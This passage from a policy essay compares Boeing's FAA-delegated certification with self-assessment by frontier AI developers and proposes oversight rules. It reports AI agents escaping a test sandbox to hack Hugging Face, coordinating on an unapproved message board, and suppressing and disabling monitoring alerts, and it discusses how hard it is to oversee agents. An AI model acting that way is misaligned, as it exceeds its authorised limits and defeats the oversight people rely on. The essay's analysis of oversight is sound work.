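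Five years later the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It had found hundreds of breaches of quality procedures at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton and at the Kansas factory of Spirit AeroSystems, a major supplier. Boeing had also presented two unairworthy aircraft to the agency for certificates. A Boeing employee outside the ODA had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the member had decided that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

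Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed penalty and pointed to a safety and quality plan it introduced in 2024 under FAA oversight, according to Michigan Public (2025). The episode is still awkward for both Boeing and the reformers, because interference had been a specific federal offence for nearly three years when the violations began, and the expert panel was interviewing Boeing staff about the same subject during that period.

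The case also shows a possible gap in the law, because the ban applies to supervisors and the FAA described the person only as an employee. The agency announced fines against the company, not against an individual. It said it had used its maximum legal authority, so Congress would have to raise the limits to allow larger fines for such violations.

In the South Carolina cases, the FAA found that unit members had done their duty despite the pressure and had made sure the aircraft were safe before issuing certificates. The Renton member also recognised that the aircraft did not comply. These people behaved as defenders of delegation say unit members do, and their conduct shows that company employees do not always give way to their employer.

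But the FAA is more likely to learn about pressure when someone resists it. A unit member who gives in has good reason to keep quiet, and so does the manager. The known cases show that some members resist, but not how many. They do suggest that pressure is a recurring problem at Boeing, since the allegations involve different factories and aircraft, and periods before and after the reforms.

### Withdrawing and restoring the final certificate

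The FAA took back from Boeing only the work of issuing final airworthiness certificates for two aircraft families. It left Boeing's other delegated work in place, and Boeing never lost the power to issue certificates for its other aircraft, as Werner reported. The dates of the changes come from View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* and the FAA's announcements.

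| Period | Who issued certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft | Who issued certificates for new 787 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Before 26 November 2019 | Boeing's unit | Boeing's unit |
| From 26 November 2019 | The FAA | Boeing's unit |
| From 15 February 2022 | The FAA | The FAA |
| From 29 September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA in alternate weeks, for some aircraft | Boeing and the FAA in alternate weeks, for some aircraft |
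| From 20 July 2026 | Boeing's unit | Boeing's unit |

The FAA withdrew the authority for the MAX while it was still reviewing MCAS and the certification process, and for the 787 because of production defects, including gaps in the fuselage. In both cases, the agency temporarily restricted one kind of finding instead of ending Boeing's ODA. The ability to withdraw only part of the authority is one of delegation's practical advantages, provided the regulator has enough inspectors to do the work it takes back.

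The FAA first tried to return the authority to Boeing in August 2023, five months before the door-plug accident, but the attempt was poorly prepared. The inspector general's October 2024 audit of Boeing's production found that the agency had used no objective criteria, according to View from the Wing. Problems with 737 inspections were increasing at the time, and the decision on the 787 rested on only three inspections. The plan was stopped because of the accident, not because the agency had done better analysis.

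The second attempt was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. In July the FAA (2026) announced that eight months of data had shown comparable production quality whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. It returned to Boeing the authority to issue them for all new aircraft of both types from 20 July.

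This is the closest thing in the record to a direct test of company employees against government staff. Both groups did the same job at the same factories in the same months, and neither the Special Committee nor the House majority had such a comparison. The result supports delegation for this job, but the FAA gave no figures in its announcement and did not explain how it had measured quality. Boeing also knew that the agency was comparing the results, so its staff had a strong reason to be careful. Similar results could also mean that both groups missed the same hidden faults, as an FAA inspector evidently did on the Alaska aircraft.

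The test also involved the kind of finding that is easiest to delegate. Issuing an airworthiness certificate means checking a finished aircraft against a design that the FAA has already approved. Certifying MCAS required judging whether an unfamiliar system was dangerous and whether pilots would cope if it failed. Success at issuing certificates is therefore weak evidence of how well delegates would make that kind of judgment.

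Werner's headline gave the broader impression that Boeing could again decide whether its own aircraft were safe. View from the Wing explained that Boeing had not gained the power to approve the designs of new MAX models, such as the MAX 7 and MAX 10, on its own.

The FAA's best argument for restoring limited authority was that more inspectors could then watch critical stages of assembly and check that mechanics were following the approved design (FAA, 2025). An inspector watching assembly is more likely to notice missing bolts than one who looks at the finished aircraft. The FAA made a similar promise about the ODA in 2005 and did not keep it, so the benefit depends on whether inspectors actually move to the riskier work.

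### Pressure at other companies

If managers at many companies pressed unit members to approve bad work, the ODA rules would be the most likely cause, but Boeing's own conduct would be a better explanation if only its managers did so. Almost all the evidence since 2019 comes from Boeing, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

Congress asked the expert panel to review every holder of an ODA for designing and producing airliners, which it defined as aircraft with at least 30 passenger seats or cargo versions of them. Only Boeing met these criteria. The panel included members from other ODA holders and suggested that its findings might help other companies, but it did not examine conditions at those firms. The door-plug investigation and the FAA's 2025 penalties also concerned Boeing and its supply chain.

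The inspector general's 2015 audit and whistleblowers who spoke to Senate investigators had already pointed to pressure at other manufacturers. This makes it unlikely that Boeing was the only offender, but it doesn't show whether Boeing was worse than the others or whether conditions changed after 2020.

The lack of similar well-known cases at other manufacturers is weak evidence that the ODA rules are sound. After the crashes, criminal prosecutors, congressional investigators, an expert panel and extra FAA inspectors all scrutinised Boeing. A manufacturer of business jets or engines that treated its ODA unit members just as badly might have escaped notice. Boeing's unit is also very large, so it would probably produce more complaints than a small one even if the pressure on each member were the same.

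Differences between Boeing's sites are some evidence that local management matters. The expert panel found that unit members outside the main Seattle-area factories felt less supported by the ODA's managers, although the same federal rules protected them all. The 2020 penalties concerned South Carolina, but the 2025 case involved a 737 MAX, which Boeing builds at Renton, so the better-supported sites had problems too.

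In April 2020 the FAA said that it had set up a separate panel, required by the 2018 reauthorization act, to survey existing ODAs and recommend better oversight. Boeing's 2016 survey has no published equivalent from another manufacturer. A survey could fill much of that gap if unit members at every company anonymously answered the same questions about pressure and the results were published by company. The comparison would still be imperfect, since no other ODA holder builds airliners of the size that the 2020 Act covers, and makers of engines or smaller aircraft have different delivery schedules and customers.

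## Which diagnosis should guide rules for AI developers that assess themselves

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test their own models and use the results to decide whether to release them. As at Boeing, employees judge their employer's product. But the FAA delegated authority to Boeing's unit members and could withdraw it, while AI developers mostly act on their own. A government that loses confidence in an AI developer's testing therefore often has no delegated authority to withdraw.

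### How developers assess their own models

Evaluators usually give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, for example in hacking or biology, while others look for bad behaviour such as lying, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A developer that finds a dangerous skill may make the model refuse certain requests from the public, and one that finds bad behaviour may disclose it or postpone the release.

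An AI developer shows that its product meets the standard, makes the finding of compliance, and often writes the standard too. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach matters such as adopting recognised standards. Each company writes its own framework, according to the legislative summary in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It is as if Boeing had drafted the MAX's certification basis and the FAA had required only that it publish the draft. Publication lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, but a company can promise little.

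The Special Committee argued that the ODA was not self-certification, because the FAA chose what to delegate and could overrule the result. AI developers in the United States cannot make that defence, so even someone who accepts the committee's whole case for delegated certification has no reason to extend it to them.

The European Union is the main exception. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also tell developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine those that refuse. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so its role is closer to inspection than to certification.

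The US government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole arrangement. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". It provides for no government-appointed auditor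 and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The internal checks and outside audits look much like those around an ODA, but no regulator oversees them as the FAA oversees an ODA.

Two of the signatories are also letting outsiders work inside the company as "embedded" evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged this in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and will publish its own results. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that nobody was forcing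 OpenAI to do this. That also means no regulator could stop the company from ending the arrangement.

### What self-assessment caught and missed in 2026

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI put its test results ahead of a product launch, much as the unit member at Boeing's Renton factory refused to sign off a noncompliant aircraft despite the delivery schedule. This is good evidence that self-assessment can work, but weaker evidence that it works without outside pressure, because OpenAI made the decision after its testing had caused a public scandal that summer.

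In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unapproved message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

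An AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, whereas MCAS could not harm an airline passenger until the FAA had certified the MAX. Rules for AI developers that apply only at release therefore come too late. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected the public from the risks of its release, but another escape could still have happened while OpenAI worked on the model internally.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth before safety and said the attack was one of 80 known incidents. *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (CBS News) reports that he also accused OpenAI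 of ignoring or missing earlier signs that agents were escaping. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta's claims are allegations, and the count of 80 is hard to interpret without a common definition of an incident.

Bonta and OpenAI are repeating the argument about Boeing. Bonta blames one company's execution, while OpenAI's defence implies that the weakness is general. If OpenAI is right, new managers and penalties at OpenAI would not remove the problem. Some evidence suggests the weakness is general. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models at three organisations during misconfigured tests, so two rival companies had similar failures within a few months of each other. There is no comparable evidence for the ODA programme, because hardly anyone has examined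 whether other manufacturers treated their unit members as Boeing did.

Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers also have to test systems that may interfere with the testing. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint refers to OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Even when a model does not interfere, its test results may not predict what it will do elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Evaluators who infer safety from good test results are assuming that the model will behave the same way elsewhere, much as Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

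### Four diagnoses and four rules

Each diagnosis of the MAX implies a different rule for AI developers.

| Diagnosis of the MAX | Rule for AI developers | Closest arrangement in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Special Committee: delegation is sound | Keep self-assessment and protect the employees who do it | The internal teams in the White House accord; whistleblower protection in SB 53 |
| Justice Department: Boeing deceived the FAA | Require developers to disclose dangers and changes, with penalties for concealment | Incident reporting under SB 53 |
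| JATR and inspector general: the FAA supervised badly | Give a regulator its own experts, who keep novel and high-risk assessments | The European Commission's power to evaluate models |
| House majority: employment creates a conflict of interest | Use assessors whom the developer does not choose, pay or dismiss | Embedded evaluators, although the developers choose them |

### Protecting the employees who do the testing

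The Special Committee's approach would leave testing with the people who know the models best and protect them from commercial pressure. Governments could introduce it quickly and at little cost. SB 53 already protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 illustrates how hard such protection is to provide. The company fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account.

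Whichever diagnosis is right, AI companies have valuable secrets and a legitimate reason to discipline people who leak them. A company can therefore offer a plausible explanation whenever it dismisses someone who talked to an outsider, and honest employees can't be sure what they may say. A law could reduce this uncertainty by naming a government office that employees may always contact, as Congress did in 2020 when it barred manufacturers and the FAA from blocking contact between unit members and agency staff.

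Protecting employees also matters less if no one has to act on what they report. If a unit member persuades the FAA that a design is unsafe, the FAA can refuse to approve it, but an AI company's assessor can usually appeal only to the executives who want to release the model.

### A duty of candour

The Justice Department's case against Boeing suggests that AI developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about dangerous capabilities, bad behaviour and important changes. Existing laws cover part of this. SB 53 requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on older law.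 He argues that the company's assurances about safety were deceptive and wants it to give up profits from what he considers risky practices.

The unreported simulator test at Boeing showed that a ban on false statements does not cover employees who keep quiet. A useful rule would list the facts that developers must disclose, including failed tests and known escapes. The penalty for breaking it would also have to exceed the gain. Boeing estimated that it had saved $243.6 million by avoiding simulator training, and an AI developer could earn far more by releasing a model early, so it might accept a $1 million fine as an expense.

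But a company can disclose only what it knows. OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so a duty of candour would not have made it report them during the attack. Developers would also need a duty to monitor their models. A reporting duty alone would penalise the companies that look hardest for dangers, because they would have the most to disclose.

### A regulator that keeps the hardest work

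The JATR and the inspector general wanted an adequately staffed FAA to concentrate on novel and dangerous designs. An AI regulator that followed this approach would let developers run routine tests but would itself test for a short, published list of dangers, such as hacking, help with biological weapons and the ability to evade monitoring. It would not delegate any of these tests to a developer merely because the two had worked together for years.

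California has instead chosen to regulate the auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813 a state agency will set criteria for "independent verification organisations", which assess AI risks. The agency can suspend an organisation that misrepresents its work or has a conflict of interest. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register. Nine days after signing, Newsom ordered officials to meet some of the original 2028 and 2029 deadlines about a year early, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. His order also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies.

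Neither law requires developers to be audited. Under SB 813, a company that has been audited can use the audit in court as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The verification organisations must report to the state every year on their methods, finances and governance, but SB 813 does not require them to report their findings on individual models. The agency could therefore know nothing about a dangerous model that one of these organisations had just examined.

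This resembles the FAA's decision in 2005 to oversee companies' procedures instead of individual engineers, and has a similar weakness. Officials who never test a model will struggle to judge whether someone else has tested it well. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers who report to federal overseers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Those overseers would still need their own experts to judge the reports.

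### Assessors the developer does not control

The House majority objected that Boeing paid the people who judged its designs. Applied to AI, that objection would call for assessors whom the developer cannot choose, pay or dismiss. Few current proposals go that far. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, argues that developers should not own or govern the evaluators, give them other significant business or make payment depend on the findings. SB 813 similarly allows verifiers to charge the company they assess at market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

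These conditions would prevent crude bribery, but an assessor who wants another contract still has a reason to please the developer. AI Frontiers makes this objection and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money on their judgment of a developer. Insurers would then have a strong incentive to be accurate about losses they expect to pay. Insurance would work less well for unprecedented disasters, which insurers could not price from experience, and for disasters too large for any insurer to cover.

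Research on AI auditing already draws lessons from the MAX crashes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) blames them partly on "excessive reliance on manufacturer self-certification" and concludes that AI auditors must be genuinely independent third parties, with public oversight. It cites a figure of 96 per cent for the share of the MAX's parts that Boeing certified itself. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* also treated delegation as a key part of the explanation. But that figure does little to explain MCAS, because the FAA was still responsible for the flight controls when Boeing made its decisive choices. The case for independent assessors is stronger for AI than for the MAX, since Boeing's employees at least had the FAA overseeing them.

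OpenAI's agreement with Transluce shows how an assessor can be only partly independent when the developer negotiates the terms. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the organisation takes no payment and controls the content of its report. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for further access and can ask for the removal of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

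Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Boeing's unit members worked under a similar restriction.

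Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. OpenAI told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. The criticism fairly describes the first phase, but the agreements improve on the ODA by letting assessors disclose the limits of their work. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its assessment. In Boeing's case, nobody outside the company knew what the FAA had not seen until investigators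 obtained Boeing's records.

### A model that changes after its safety tests

Suppose a developer tests a model in March, finds that it cannot break into a well-defended computer network, and writes a safety assessment for a planned June release. In April its engineers train the model further on programming and connect it to tools that let it run its own code. The model can now break into such networks. The engineers consider the April work routine, so nobody repeats the test or updates the assessment. Boeing's safety assessment was out of date in the same way when the FAA certified the MAX.

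If the law only protects the developer's own assessors, the outcome depends on whether one of them hears about the April training. An assessor who does can demand a new test with less fear of dismissal. But the manager responsible for the June release can reply that the model passed the tests in the company's framework, as Boeing's staff replied that MCAS violated no requirement, and the model may still go on sale even if the assessor is right.

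A duty of candour would work only if it covered the right facts. A developer that has to report only known dangers has nothing to report here, because it has not looked for any since March, and it may prefer not to look. If it has to report changes, it must report the April work whatever its engineers think of it. The law could require a report after a certain amount of further training, a new tool or wider permission to act without supervision. It would have to count small changes together, or a developer could split a large one into several that each fall below the limit. The government would then know that something had changed, but it would need someone able to understand what the change might do.

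An expert regulator that had kept responsibility for the hacking tests could repeat them and delay the release, but only if it learned what had happened in April. Otherwise it would be in the position of the FAA engineer who recommended delegating review of MCAS based on an assessment that Boeing's changes had made outdated. Reserving a test for the regulator protects the public only if the regulator knows when its earlier results no longer apply.

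Independent assessors would have less reason than employees to accept that the training was routine. But an assessor who arrived in March for six weeks might have left before the engineers finished, and so given an honest opinion about the wrong model. One who stayed would need to see training records without the developer's approval for each request.

The new danger in this example comes from the model and its tools together, so a test of either alone might miss it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, starts from the MAX crashes and argues for audits of how components fit together. The JATR made a similar point about the angle-of-attack sensors, which Boeing had not changed but which became dangerous once MCAS relied on them. The developer in the example should repeat its tests on the combined system, even if it bought the tools from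 a company that tested them thoroughly.

The timing of review also matters, because the model becomes dangerous in April and the developer's staff may use it for two months before its release in June. The Hugging Face attack happened at this stage of development. A regulator that looked only at the June version would have no influence over those two months, when the model could already escape.

### Why the supervision diagnosis transfers best

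The JATR and the inspector general offer the best diagnosis to guide AI rules, provided that lawmakers combine their remedy with a duty to report changes. AI developers have able employees, published frameworks and a growing number of outside evaluators, but most governments have not created a public authority that can question a developer's account of a model, test the model and stop the developer. The FAA had those powers over Boeing and used them badly.

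The other rules depend on such an authority to be fully effective. Protected employees need someone to report to, disclosures need a competent reader, and independent assessors need someone other than the developer to appoint them and act on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on development decisions. A developer can choose to let evaluations influence its decisions, as OpenAI apparently did with its own tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it can also choose not to when a rival is about to release a better model.

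The FAA had experts and legal power and still certified the MAX, so expert supervision might fail in the same way for AI. But the reasons for the FAA's failure are fairly clear. Its engineers had incomplete documents, nobody told the right people about the change, and the agency had no independent way to recognise that MCAS was important. A duty to report defined changes addresses the first two problems directly and reduces the third, because the developer no longer decides what counts as new. When FAA engineers did have full information, during the review of the redesigned MAX, they and Boeing found another hazard, one that had not caused either crash.

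Regulators can also come to favour the companies they supervise. FAA managers sometimes overruled specialists after hearing from Boeing. An AI regulator would face a similar risk because it would deal with a handful of companies that have far more money and technical staff than it does. Requiring officials to give written reasons for overruling a specialist and to disclose private meetings would make favouritism easier to detect, and Congress adopted both measures for certification disputes in 2020. These measures would not prevent political leaders from siding with industry, and President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC. A strong federal regulator is therefore unlikely soon, and the European Commission and American states are more likely to try the idea first.

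The House majority's diagnosis, conflict of interest, is the closest alternative. The conflict is worse at an AI company than it was at Boeing, because the developer employs the people who advise on the final decision and also makes that decision. This is a reasonable argument for putting independence first, but independent assessors without legal power get only the access the developer grants, as the OpenAI agreements show. Rules can provide both independence and legal power. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so assessors need not be permanent officials or contractors chosen by the developer.

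The remaining diagnoses still supply part of the rule. Developers should keep testing their own models for the reason the Special Committee gave, that they know them best. They should face penalties large enough to deter concealment. But they should not make the final judgment alone on the most dangerous capabilities.

### Cost, expertise and secrecy

Critics will say this costs too much and slows development. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws because they could add to a patchwork of rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). That is a good argument for having one national regulator instead of fifty state regulators. OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

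The regulator's workload would probably be smaller than in aviation, because only a few companies build frontier models and the regulator would keep only a few kinds of test. The FAA's workload was the Special Committee's best argument for delegation, but workload is a much weaker argument for leaving everything to AI developers. However, developers change their models much more often than Boeing changes an airliner. If the reporting thresholds were too low, the regulator would receive more notices than it could review and would soon start approving them without reading them.

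Expertise is a harder problem. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days in total at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, acknowledged that there were not yet good methods for overseeing groups of agents. Complex software is hard to check in aviation too. According to AirInsight's *The Future and the FAA*, regulators would need nearly as long to analyse aircraft software as its makers had taken to develop it.

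A regulator could hire some of the people who now work for evaluators and appoint others to assess particular models. Strict independence rules would shrink the pool of candidates, since many of the best have worked for the developers. Under AB 1405's moderate rule, an auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the audit's subject at the developer. The regulator's staff would also have to run some tests themselves, because an agency that only read other people's reports would lose expertise, as the FAA's Boeing office did as it delegated more.

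If nobody knows how to design a test, hiring more people won't produce one. The regulator could instead limit how widely a developer uses a model, including inside the company, until better methods exist. The FAA did something similar after the door-plug accident when it capped MAX production instead of trying to inspect every aircraft more thoroughly. A cap would be crude and would sometimes restrict a safe model.

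Developers have good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A thief who copied a model or the method for removing its safeguards could do far more harm than a rival who copied a drawing of MCAS. These reasons justify limits on publication but not on inspection. Federal regulations let the FAA examine an ODA holder's facilities and records at any time without publishing what it finds.

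Current arrangements for embedded evaluators rely heavily on publication, and they work worst where secrecy is greatest. If Transluce finds a serious fault in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, it can tell OpenAI's executives and the board committee that oversees safety, but it cannot publish the finding. A regulator could receive the same finding in confidence and order the company to act on it. The regulator's inspectors could reduce the risk of theft by reading the most sensitive records on the developer's premises and taking away only their conclusions.
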